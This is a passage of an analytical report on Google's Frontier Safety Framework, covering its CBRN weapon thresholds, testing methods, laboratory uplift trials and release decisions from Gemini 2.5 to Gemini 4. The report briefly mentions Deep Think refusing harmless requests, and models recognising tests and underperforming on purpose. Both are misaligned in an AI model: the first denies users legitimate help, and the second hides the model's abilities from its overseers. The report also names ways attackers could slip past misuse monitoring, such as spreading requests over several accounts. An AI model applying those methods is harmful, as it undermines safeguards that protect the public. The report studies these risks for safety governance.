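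The omission matters less for releases, because Google still can't release a model at the CCL externally until the governance body is satisfied with its safeguards. Losing the explicit option to pause development matters more. Under version 3.1, Google accepts the risk of developing such a model further if its weights have the recommended level of security, or if Google judges the security adequate for some other reason. This implies that development should stop if neither condition is met, but a commitment to stop isn't stated in the text.

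Version 3.1 is a little firmer on this point than version 3. It introduces the conditions with "if", where version 3 used "if, for example" and so left room for others. But the condition would rarely force Google to stop, because Google can judge its own security adequate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clearer rule from OpenAI, which says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because its Critical level is much higher than Google's CBRN threshold. OpenAI also says it expects to update its framework before any model reaches that level, so it could change the rule before having to follow it. Read literally, the rule also lets OpenAI resume development once it has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. Still, OpenAI's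 rule names an action and a condition for ending it, while Google's current response-plan rules name neither.

### Recalibration or a moving line?

Google has been able to adjust its alert thresholds since version 2, originally because progress might make the safety buffer too small, which is a reason to lower a threshold. Version 3.1 adds an option that is likely to be used to raise one. If a model sets off an alert but Google finds that the risks are acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL, Google may update the threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". In the same situation, versions 2 and 3 suggested adding assessments instead.

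The company has good reasons to want this option. A model may do very well on a written test while being of little use to an attacker. If every new model sets off the alert, the company can no longer use it to identify which models need attention, and staff may start treating alerts as routine.

In the invented example, the company could have a good or a bad reason to raise the alert threshold. Suppose experts study a model that scored 70 and conclude that a model would need to score 95, rather than 80, to be at the CCL. The company can then raise the alert threshold from 68 to 83 and keep its 12-point buffer. But if it has learned nothing new about the CCL and raises the threshold to 76 to get fewer alerts, the buffer shrinks to 4 points. A model at 75 would then set off no alert and could be at 87, above the CCL, by the next test.

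Google's conditions are supposed to prevent the second kind of change by requiring that the model be distant from the CCL. If alert thresholds are only marginally below CCLs, a model that reaches one should seldom be distant from the CCL, so Google should seldom be able to change the threshold. When it does, the original threshold must have been in the wrong place, which supports Google's description of the change as a correction.

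Google sees the result before it decides whether the model is far from the uplift threshold, and by then it may already want to release the model. It doesn't have to publish the old alert threshold, the new one or the evidence for moving it, and no outsider has to agree. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether Google moved the alert threshold to correct a mistake or to allow a release. Google could make this clearer by applying a new alert threshold only to later models and completing the response plan for the model that set off the alert.

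Google's CBRN alert had probably become harder to set off even before version 3.1, since Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not. That time, Google had also rewritten the CCL, which gave at least a stated reason for the alert to move. The new rules didn't remove all of Google's alerts, since Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro set off the cyber alert under version 3, as two earlier models had before the change.

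## How Google tests models against the threshold

Google can't watch terrorists use its models, so it has to infer what they could do from indirect tests. It asks the model questions, has experts play the attacker, pays outside testers, and looks at how well ordinary people do laboratory work with help from AI. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests treating these tests like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

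Google's threshold is about people with few or moderate resources, but most of its methods barely touch on resources.

| Method | What it measures | Who stands in for the attacker | What it shows about resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model picks the right answer | Nobody | Nothing |
| Open-ended questions | How accurate, complete and usable the answers are | An imagined person in the question | Whether answers suit someone with a given budget or equipment |
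| Expert red teaming | How much experts can get from the model beyond what is on the web | Experts | What experts guess a person with few resources could do |
| Outside testing | Depends on the testers | Mostly experts | Nothing specific in the published results |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete practical tasks | Volunteers | Depends on what the researchers provide |

### Multiple-choice questions

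The multiple-choice tests in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, come from three publicly described question sets. The sets cover laboratory biology, troubleshooting failed virology experiments, and hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. Google shuffled the answer options, ran each set 100 times and published the average scores in a chart. None of the three covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

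These tests have no human participants, so the score does not depend on the eventual user's expertise or facilities.

Google mainly uses the scores to rule out danger, since a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much with a weapon. A high-scoring model may still be of little use, because Google considers this knowledge "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. The reasoning is sound, but it is reassuring only when scores are low, and many no longer are. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that models had largely topped out on two of the three sets by June 2025. The exception was the virology set, on which expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% in their own specialities. *LABBench2* (2026), which describes a harder successor to the laboratory set, reports that models have also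 passed human level on the original set's questions about assembling DNA.

Ho and Berg estimated that benchmarks of this type made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biorisk tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Outsiders can use benchmarks to compare companies, but some of the questions poorly reflect the problems an attacker would face. In one part of the laboratory set, the question writers put a mistake into a published protocol and ask the model to find it. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

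Newer tests that ask for a whole plan are much harder. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) requires models to design complete procedures for assembling DNA. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the time. It failed to solve 14 of the 50 tasks even with ten attempts at each. It failed more often by skipping checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely, and seldom for lack of basic knowledge.

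The same score can therefore mean different amounts of help for different people. An experienced biologist could ask the model ten times and pick out the plan that works, while a novice might spend a month following one that doesn't. Both would also need somewhere to work, which no question set accounts for.

### Open-ended questions

Google also asks its models open-ended questions about individual steps of a longer attack, and specialists grade the answers for accuracy, completeness and how easily someone could act on them. For the Gemini 2.5 models, the questions ranged from those a non-expert might ask to those that mostly only someone with a PhD and many years of experience could ask. The non-expert questions matter because a novice often doesn't know what to ask.

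This is the only one of Google's question tests that covers an attacker's resources. The Gemini 2.5 questions varied the type of attacker and the equipment, and the Gemini 3 Pro questions also varied resource levels. A grader can therefore check whether the model adapts its advice to someone with a small budget. But the grader is a specialist reading a text, and has to guess whether a less capable person could follow it with worse equipment. Google DeepMind also describes its longer Gemini 3 Pro conversations as "static", which presumably means the testers wrote every question in advance, whereas a real user would ask about whatever they hadn't understood.

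Google did not test the Gemini 2.5 models with its own open-ended questions on chemistry, even though the threshold covers chemical weapons. It left that subject to its outside testers. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, Google was reporting results for all domains.

Google has published only short written summaries of the answers. It doesn't give the number of questions or graders, or any scores, so an outsider can't tell whether the model gave a usable answer once in a hundred tries or once in five. Ho and Berg similarly complain that AI companies often leave out details that would be harmless to publish, such as who did the testing.

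### Experts playing the attacker

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes red teaming in which eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios from beginning to end, considering what "a low resourced actor" would need. Google DeepMind then surveyed the experts on how much the model raised the likelihood of a successful attack and how much time it would save.

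This comes closer to measuring uplift than any question set does. The experts thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack, and their assessment was one of the main reasons Google DeepMind decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind didn't publish the experts' estimates, but said the experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

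That disagreement greatly affects expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert thinks an attacker has a 0.01% chance of succeeding without AI, another thinks 1%, and both think the model doubles it. The first expert predicts a rise of 0.01 percentage points and the second a rise of 1 point, so the second expects a hundred times as much added harm from the same number of attempts.

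Experts also differ from the low-resourced actors they stand in for. As with OpenAI's expert-written questions, their knowledge can make the model look more useful than it would be to a novice, especially if they fill in missing steps without realising it. An expert is a better substitute for a trained biologist with little money, but still has to imagine not having the equipment. In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind names access to restricted tools and materials as an obstacle for attackers, who also need specialised knowledge and skills. But having an expert talk to a chatbot only tests whether it helps with knowledge and planning.

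### The comparison with web search

Google judges much of this help against what an attacker could find online. For Gemini 3 Pro, the experts had a short summary of the information available online for each stage. A summary like this depends on who did the searching. A specialist might quickly find information that a novice would never find, because the specialist knows the right terms and which sources to trust.

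If specialists wrote the summaries, the comparison probably understates how much the model helps a novice. Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave some uplift over search by combining scattered procedures and filling in gaps. Google DeepMind classed similar help from Gemini 3 Pro as time saving. That may be accurate for a trained biologist, but a novice who could never have combined the procedures alone gains the ability to do so.

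The threshold's baseline is a web without generative AI, which is also getting harder to find. For a fair comparison, testers have to block AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, which already had over 1.5 billion monthly users by June 2025.

### Outside testers

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google paid a few independent groups to test an early version for several weeks. The testing was fairly independent because the groups chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. Google's specialists then rated how serious the model's answers were and decided whether they crossed a CCL.

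These testers could turn off safety filters only as far as users of Google's developer platform could. That presumably left the model's trained refusals in place. Since a CCL describes a model without safeguards, a refusal could have hidden an ability that should have counted. The testers also didn't test the final version of the model.

Google doesn't name its CBRN testers and has published little about their methods. For nuclear and radiological risks, the main published finding on Gemini 3 Pro is a rating of "moderate" misuse potential on a four-step scale. The chemical and biological testers were more informative because they distinguished technically trained users from less trained ones. The outside testers of Deep Think found occasional errors that only an expert would spot. Google has published no similar comparison between users with and without equipment.

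Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon again includes independent testing. It puts "additional static evaluations" in a short section after a much longer CCL assessment, so fixed question sets seem to have become a supplement. The CBRN chapter adds a new topic, "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Such a model could appear to lack knowledge it has in every test described so far.

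### From a good answer to an attack

A model's correct answer helps an attacker only if they ask the question, recognise that the answer is correct, can carry it out by hand, and have the materials and a place to work. The answer also has to get them past a step they couldn't have managed otherwise.

Question sets test only the model's answers. Red teaming also tests how well the user asks questions and judges the answers, but that user is an expert. Neither tests the physical work, and the inference from test results to uplift is weakest there. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, models now beat the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. Yet when novices used leading models in a real laboratory in 2025, they did little better than novices who had only the web.

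### Google and human trials

*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no human uplift trials at Google DeepMind. In these trials, some people get the model and others don't. The comparison found one at Anthropic and none at the other five companies. It rated Google DeepMind's CBRN reporting as moderately detailed and Anthropic's as highly detailed.

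In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with Claude or with only basic internet resources. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Planning an acquisition does involve resources, but participants didn't have to obtain anything or enter a laboratory.

This had partly changed by November 2025. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it was "investing in wet lab uplift trials", which are trials of practical laboratory work. It gave no results from a trial of its own, but considered preliminary results from one it attributed to Panoplia Laboratories.

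The full paper came out in February 2026 under the name of another organisation, Active Site. It almost certainly describes the same trial, because the trial's registration documents are on Panoplia's website and the funding, design and use of Gemini 2.5 all match. A group outside Google ran the trial. Participants could switch freely between Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it can't show how much help Gemini gave on its own.

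### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. Righetti, whose estimates of attackers' abilities appeared earlier, is one of its senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and staff from Google DeepMind and other AI companies helped design and run it.

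The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the web and 77 to use the web plus AI models without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the web-only group.

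Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks were harmless but used skills similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- growing human cells
- assembling DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring an amount of RNA

The researchers gave only the goals. Participants had to work out the methods, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without help from staff.

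The main outcome was success at all three of the middle tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved this, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI). The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was larger and significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

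Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group, which suggests that the models helped novices get further even when they didn't finish.

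The trial was too small to be very informative about the main outcome. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help, though the pooled estimate is fairly good evidence that they didn't help enormously.

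Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell during the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

### How much the wrong advice mattered

Another explanation for the small effect is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, the only one the AI group completed less often than the web group.

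Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, an analytical problem that a good model should be able to solve. This step seemed to cause little trouble, since 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, according to the original coding. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so the main problem appeared to be a lack of manual skill.

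But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, and only some of those pieces were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, they found that 27 had the wrong pieces and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the practical work from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

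The higher figure may overstate the participants' ability, because the 29 who made the right choices may have been more capable than the rest. Some of the others might have failed at the lab work even with the right choices. Still, the recount shows that many participants could not have succeeded, however good their lab skills were.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but they based the prediction on the models' advice and did no new laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* gives a reason for caution, because even the best model of late 2026 usually failed to plan a complete DNA procedure. However, that test is harder than the trial's task, which Hong and colleagues had simplified.

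Given the reanalysis, the 2025 trial is a poor guide to current models. Google DeepMind was already using the trial as evidence about a newer model than the ones participants had. It noted this, but the gap between the trial's models and current ones is now much wider.

### What an equipped laboratory hides

The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025, AI models gave novices at most modest help with a typical laboratory task. It is much weaker evidence about people with few resources, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues say that they left out acquiring materials and setting up a workspace, and that their results don't show whether participants could do so alone.

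Of the attackers in the earlier grid, a novice in a well-equipped laboratory is closest to a member of a rich group with few competent scientists. The match isn't exact, since participants had no colleagues to help them and only 156 hours in the laboratory, but they had far better equipment than an untrained person working alone would have. Google's threshold leaves that rich group out if "low-resourced" is read narrowly.

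The result can't safely be applied to a low-resourced actor. A model might help them less, because advice about an instrument is useless to someone who doesn't have it, or more, by showing them how to manage with less. Ho and Berg warn that laboratory trials may overestimate uplift when they provide infrastructure that a real attacker would struggle to get, and may underestimate it because real attackers could have more time and motivation than the participants.

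The trial has even less to say about a trained biologist with no money, since the entry rules excluded anyone with much laboratory experience.

Resources matter more if skill is a weaker barrier than many people think. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives little protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on skills people learn from a mentor. But very few completed the whole sequence.

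### A test that separates skill from resources

A better trial would vary skill and resources separately. Researchers could recruit novices and trained biologists and give both the same harmless tasks. Within each set, they would randomly assign people to ample or limited resources, and to the web alone or the web plus an AI model, for a total of eight groups.

People with ample resources would work in a laboratory like Active Site's. The others would get a sparsely equipped room, a fixed budget and a catalogue with realistic prices and delivery times, so they would have to choose what to buy. Everyone would have the same safety supervision. The researchers can't randomly assign skill, and trained biologists may differ from novices in other ways, such as patience. But the researchers can still fairly compare people with and without AI within each set.

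The next table shows one possible result, with invented numbers.

| Skill | Resources | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Ample | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Novice | Limited | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Trained | Ample | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Trained | Limited | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

A trial like Active Site's would find only the 10-point increase in the top row. That estimate would be ten times too high for a novice with few resources and half the true figure for a trained person with few resources. Google's current threshold covers both people, so the company could overestimate or underestimate the increase without knowing it. If the real increases turned out to be similar with ample and limited resources, Google could rely on ordinary laboratory trials with more confidence.

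The main difficulty is the number of people needed. Active Site planned for about 75 per group, assuming that AI would more than double a success rate of 18.8%. If the success rate without AI is instead about 6%, detecting a doubling to 12% with the same reliability would take nearly 400 people per group by the standard formula, or about 3,100 in all. Researchers could need fewer people if they scored how far each person gets instead of only whether they finish. They could also start with a cheaper desk study in which people plan a project and spend an imaginary budget. That would test how well a model helps with scarce resources, but not whether anyone could do the work.

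Google would first have to define "limited" resources, and it could add a third level for "medium" resources. It should keep secret any methods people found for managing with fewer resources.

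## How the warnings affected releases from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google's CBRN warnings have clearly led it to add safeguards to its models. There is much less evidence that a warning delayed a release or limited who could use a model. The table gives the first CBRN finding Google reported for each main release.

| Model | Release | Framework version | CBRN finding | Safeguards | Who got access |
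|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 2 | CCL not reached | General safety training and filters | The public, at first as an experimental model |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 2 | Alert threshold reached; "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" | Blocks on dangerous answers, monitoring, account closures, an internal safety case | Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan |
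| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 | Neither alert threshold nor CCL reached | CBRN safeguards kept as a precaution | The public |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3 | Neither alert threshold nor CCL reached | CBRN safeguards kept | The public |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (restricted), 13 October (public) | 3.1 | CCL not ruled out for biology | Safety training, safeguards during use, monitoring, account closures, a safety case | Vetted cyber defenders, then the public |
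| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (announced), 10 November (public) | 3.1 | None in launch coverage | Improved versions of Argon's guardrails | Vetted cyber defenders, then the public |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. About two weeks later, on 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that the model was still an experimental release. It published a card for the preview version later that month, and then gave fuller CBRN results in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models.

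Google's reply was weak, because the public could already use the model, and an attacker gets the same help from an experimental model as from a finished one. But the missing model card doesn't show that 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Google found that it had not reached the CCL, and later named Deep Think as the first model to reach the CBRN alert threshold, so 2.5 Pro must have been below that threshold too. For the first few weeks, though, outsiders had to take Google's word for this.

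Readers could check only part of Google's evaluations afterwards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with those on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology troubleshooting test. But unlike the other two companies, Google left out the human scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the model did better than a virologist.

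None of the compared reports gave concrete conditions that would have proved Google's conclusion wrong. Google could have written, for example, that it would no longer rule out the CCL if experts judged the model's help sufficient at a certain number of attack stages. Without such a condition, "CCL not reached" could describe a model far below the threshold or one just short of it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyber attacks. Google responded with safeguards and more frequent testing, and kept the model on the market. Google had this precedent when the first CBRN alert came a few months later.

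### The alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. When Google announced it in May 2025, the company said it was taking extra time for safety tests and would start with trusted testers. Google released it to the public on 1 August. Google held the model back for safety testing, but it announced this more than two months before it reported any CBRN alert, so the alert can't have caused the whole delay.

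Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests on Deep Think because the model was exceptionally different from the 2.5 Pro models the company had tested before. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind found in the CBRN tests that Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold.

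Google could not determine whether the model had also reached the CCL, which at that time concerned help to "a low-resourced actor". Experts saw substantial uplift in parts of an attack, and some answers to the open-ended questions were "potentially actionable and practically realistic". But the model did not consistently get a user through all the steps that Google considered bottlenecks, meaning complex steps crucial to the attack. The outside testers had only interim results at launch.

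Google DeepMind wrote that its earlier models had lacked the details needed by "a low-resourced actor, as defined by the CCL", but the CCL did not define the term. This vagueness may have made the decision harder. The outside testers found occasional mistakes that only an expert would spot. Such a mistake could stop a novice, but a virologist with no money might quickly correct it.

### What Google did about the Deep Think alert

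Google DeepMind wrote that it had added safeguards as a precaution "in response to our assessment on CBRN". It also wrote an internal safety case, though an alert alone did not require one, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. Google treated the model as though it might be at the CCL. This was the right way to handle the uncertainty, because waiting for a final verdict would have left a possibly dangerous model on the market without the extra protection.

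Some safeguards are meant to stop the model from giving a dangerous answer. Others apply afterwards, when an automated system checks past use for signs of misuse and people, including CBRN specialists, review what it flags. If they confirm serious misuse, Google can disable the account. Red teams keep testing whether users can get around these measures.

Google justifies monitoring by arguing that building a CBRN weapon takes a long time, so an attacker would need many conversations and Google would have many chances to catch them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each suspicious conversation had an independent 5% chance of leading Google to the user, a novice who needed 50 such conversations would have about a 92% chance of being caught. A trained biologist who needed help with only a few steps might have five, which would give about a 23% chance. Monitoring therefore protects better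 against people who lack skill than against skilled people who lack resources, even though the threshold was written in terms of resources.

The review also works only if Google catches the attacker in time. It happens after the model has answered, so the attacker keeps the answer even if Google closes the account. An attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no reviewer sees more than a few. The safety case therefore had to depend heavily on the measures that block answers immediately.

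The alert did not lead to stronger protection against theft. Google DeepMind noted that its security already met RAND's level 2, the level the company recommended for the CCL.

It is less clear whether the alert affected access. Google offered Deep Think through its AI Ultra subscription and limited each person's use. Google DeepMind said these limits help make harmful information harder to extract, but did not say it had introduced them for that purpose. Deep Think needs a lot of computing power for each answer, which would be reason enough to charge a high price and limit its use.

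Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, and it scored 9.9% lower than 2.5 Pro on following instructions while staying safe. Google DeepMind reported this under general content safety, so the CBRN safeguards may have had little to do with it.

By November, Google DeepMind had concluded after further analysis that Deep Think was below the CCL. The alert was still useful, because an early warning is supposed to go off before anyone is sure. Its downside was that Google applied safeguards that turned out to be stricter than the threshold required. Google published the new conclusion without explaining which evidence had changed its assessment. It had also rewritten the threshold in the meantime, and did not state clearly whether the further analysis used the old wording or the new.

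### Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro under the new wording

Gemini 3 Pro was below both the CCL and the alert threshold, but Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place and wrote that it would "continue to take a precautionary approach". The Deep Think alert may have led Google to build these safeguards, but from Gemini 3 Pro onward, their presence is no longer evidence that a model set off an alert.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) gives the same verdict for the next model. Google released that model through its consumer app, its services for developers and businesses, and its note-taking product NotebookLM. The reasons given for the two verdicts differ slightly.

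| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What the model provides | "accurate and occasionally actionable information" | "highly accurate and actionable information" |
| What it lacks | "generally fails" to give novel or sufficiently complete and detailed instructions | "still fails" to do so "for critical stages" |
| Who would need this | Low to medium resourced threat actors | Low to medium resourced threat actors |

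Google acknowledged more capability in Gemini 3.1 Pro than in Gemini 3 Pro. It now described the model's information as actionable rather than occasionally actionable, and said the missing instructions were those for critical stages. This is consistent with the model getting closer to the threshold. It is weak evidence, because Google may not have weighed each word, but the wording was most of the evidence available to outsiders. For details of the tests, Google DeepMind referred readers to its report on the previous model.

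The explanation also fits some attackers better than others. Incomplete instructions are a serious obstacle for an untrained person working alone. A team with a modest budget and one good biologist, the kind of group that the word "medium" brought under the threshold, could fill in more of the gaps. Google gave one reason for the whole range of actors, so a reader can't tell whether its conclusion is as well supported for the most capable of them as for the least.

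### Did the new wording affect the verdict?

It probably affected the alert. Its effect on the CCL verdict is less clear, since Google eventually judged Deep Think to be below the CCL as well.

Gemini 3 Pro's result may simply reflect Google's comparison of an ordinary model with one that reasons at much greater length, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's result makes this explanation less convincing. Google DeepMind focused its full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Deep Think mode, the same kind of extended reasoning that had set off the alert six months earlier, and the model still stayed below the alert threshold. Even without Deep Think mode, it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, about ten points more than the old Deep Think, so it was hardly a weaker model in general.

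A second explanation is that experts found the newer models less helpful for this purpose. They reported "substantial uplift" from Deep Think in some parts of an attack, but "minimal uplift" from Gemini 3 Pro in all four domains. That difference could explain the missing alert without any change in the threshold. But Google also changed the comparison. The Deep Think experts estimated how much the model improved on web searches, while the Gemini 3 Pro experts worked from written summaries of what the web offered, which can make a model look less useful.

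Google partly attributes the absence of an alert to the new Framework, since it reported the result "under the updated FSF". Adding medium-resourced attackers could only make an alert more likely, so the remaining explanations are the move to expected harm, the new tests, or both. Google could separate their effects by running the old Deep Think through the new assessment and publishing the result.

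Critics also made the more practical complaint that Google did not name the outside testers in its Gemini 3 Pro report. One reader argued, in a comment published on the AI commentator Zvi's blog, that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer. Google DeepMind says that it chooses testers for their expertise and that they use their own methods. This addresses doubts about their competence but doesn't let anyone check the claim. Keeping attack scenarios secret prevents misuse, but naming a testing organisation would help an attacker very little.

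### Gemini 4 Argon

With Gemini 4 Argon, as earlier with Deep Think, Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL for biology. It released the model with a safety case.

The warning returned under wording that covers more actors but requires severe expected harm. This counts against the suspicion that Google had made the threshold too hard to reach when it rewrote it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in February 2026, and less than eight months later Google could not rule out that a newer model had reached the CCL itself.

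In the 3.1 Pro model card, Google DeepMind had relied on its safety buffer to assume that models developed before the next regular test would stay below the CCL. Unless a model between 3.1 Pro and Argon set off the alert, Google had no advance notice from the buffer. This had little effect on users, because Google assessed Argon before releasing it to the public, but it could matter more for preparation, since safeguards take time to build. It helped that Google had kept its CBRN safeguards running on models that did not strictly need them, which the Framework did not guarantee.

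Argon has broadly the same kinds of safeguards as Deep Think. Google DeepMind lists training, safeguards that operate while the model is in use, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. It evaluated the safeguards for coverage and for robustness against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. A safety case needs both. In a hypothetical example where the safeguards fail to recognise 2% of dangerous requests and a jailbreak defeats them in 1% of the rest, about 3% of the requests get through. Even if the safeguards were perfectly robust, the 2% they never recognised would still get through.

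Whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable depends on the attacker. Someone who makes 50 requests would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, if the attempts are independent. One answer may be enough for a trained person who is stuck at a single step, but it may be of little use to a novice who needs help at every stage.

Argon's safety case also had to support a wider release than Deep Think's. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, its chief AI architect announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Developer access makes monitoring harder because developers build products for people Google may never deal with directly. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, the requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. An AI company may see such a platform as a single busy account, and closing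 it cuts off every user because of what one did.

The public release suggests that Google considered its safeguards strong enough to let scientists use a model that might be at the biological threshold. In September, Anthropic had taken a more restrictive view, arguing that the strongest biological abilities should be reserved for vetted users. The two positions are compatible if Google's safeguards withhold those abilities from ordinary users. But if they mainly catch obvious requests from novices, Google was taking a risk that Anthropic had decided against.

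### Why Argon went to cyber defenders first

Before the public release, Google offered Argon only to a selected group. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that the first users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who use Google's models to find and fix security flaws in their own systems. This suggests that Google limited the release because of cybersecurity risk rather than the CBRN finding. Early access could help defenders fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool, but it doesn't prepare anyone for a biological attack.

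Google first limited the model to users chosen for their work in computer security, and the public release two weeks later included scientists. A restriction made for biological reasons would probably have been different. Google might have opened the model to most users while limiting its answers on virology, or started with vetted laboratories.

As a side effect, the restricted period reduced biological risk a little, because fewer people could use the model. But version 3.1 of the Framework treats access for outside organisations as an external release, so it mattered which safeguards Google lifted for Fairwind members. If it lifted only the cyber safeguards, the biology safeguards still protected against misuse. If it lifted them all, it was relying on its vetting of members, and a check designed to find honest security engineers may not be the best way to identify someone with an interest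 in pathogens.

Google published its safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon more promptly than it had for 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on the day of the public release in October, and the full safety report, of more than 90 pages, is from the same month. Google had therefore published an account of the model's safety by the time the public could use it, as earlier critics had asked.

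### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, 15 days after Argon's public release. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), called it Google's strongest model and stressed cybersecurity and long tasks. Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, described improved guardrails against cyber attacks and false statements, and tests of whether the model cheats, but mentioned no CBRN finding.

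Carbon also went to Fairwind members first. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced wider access on 10 November, 13 days after the model's debut. Argon's public release also came 13 days after its announcement. The matching intervals suggest a standard head start for cyber defenders, although this is an inference from two cases.

If Google could not rule out the biological CCL for Argon, it would need new evidence to rule it out for Carbon, a stronger model, a few weeks later. It might find such evidence, since it cleared Deep Think after further study and Carbon's gains may be mostly in programming. Otherwise, Google would have to treat Carbon as possibly at the CCL too, and show that the safety case for Argon still held for a model that can work on its own for longer. An attacker could ask such a model to carry a problem through many steps in one session, leaving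 fewer separate conversations for monitoring to catch.
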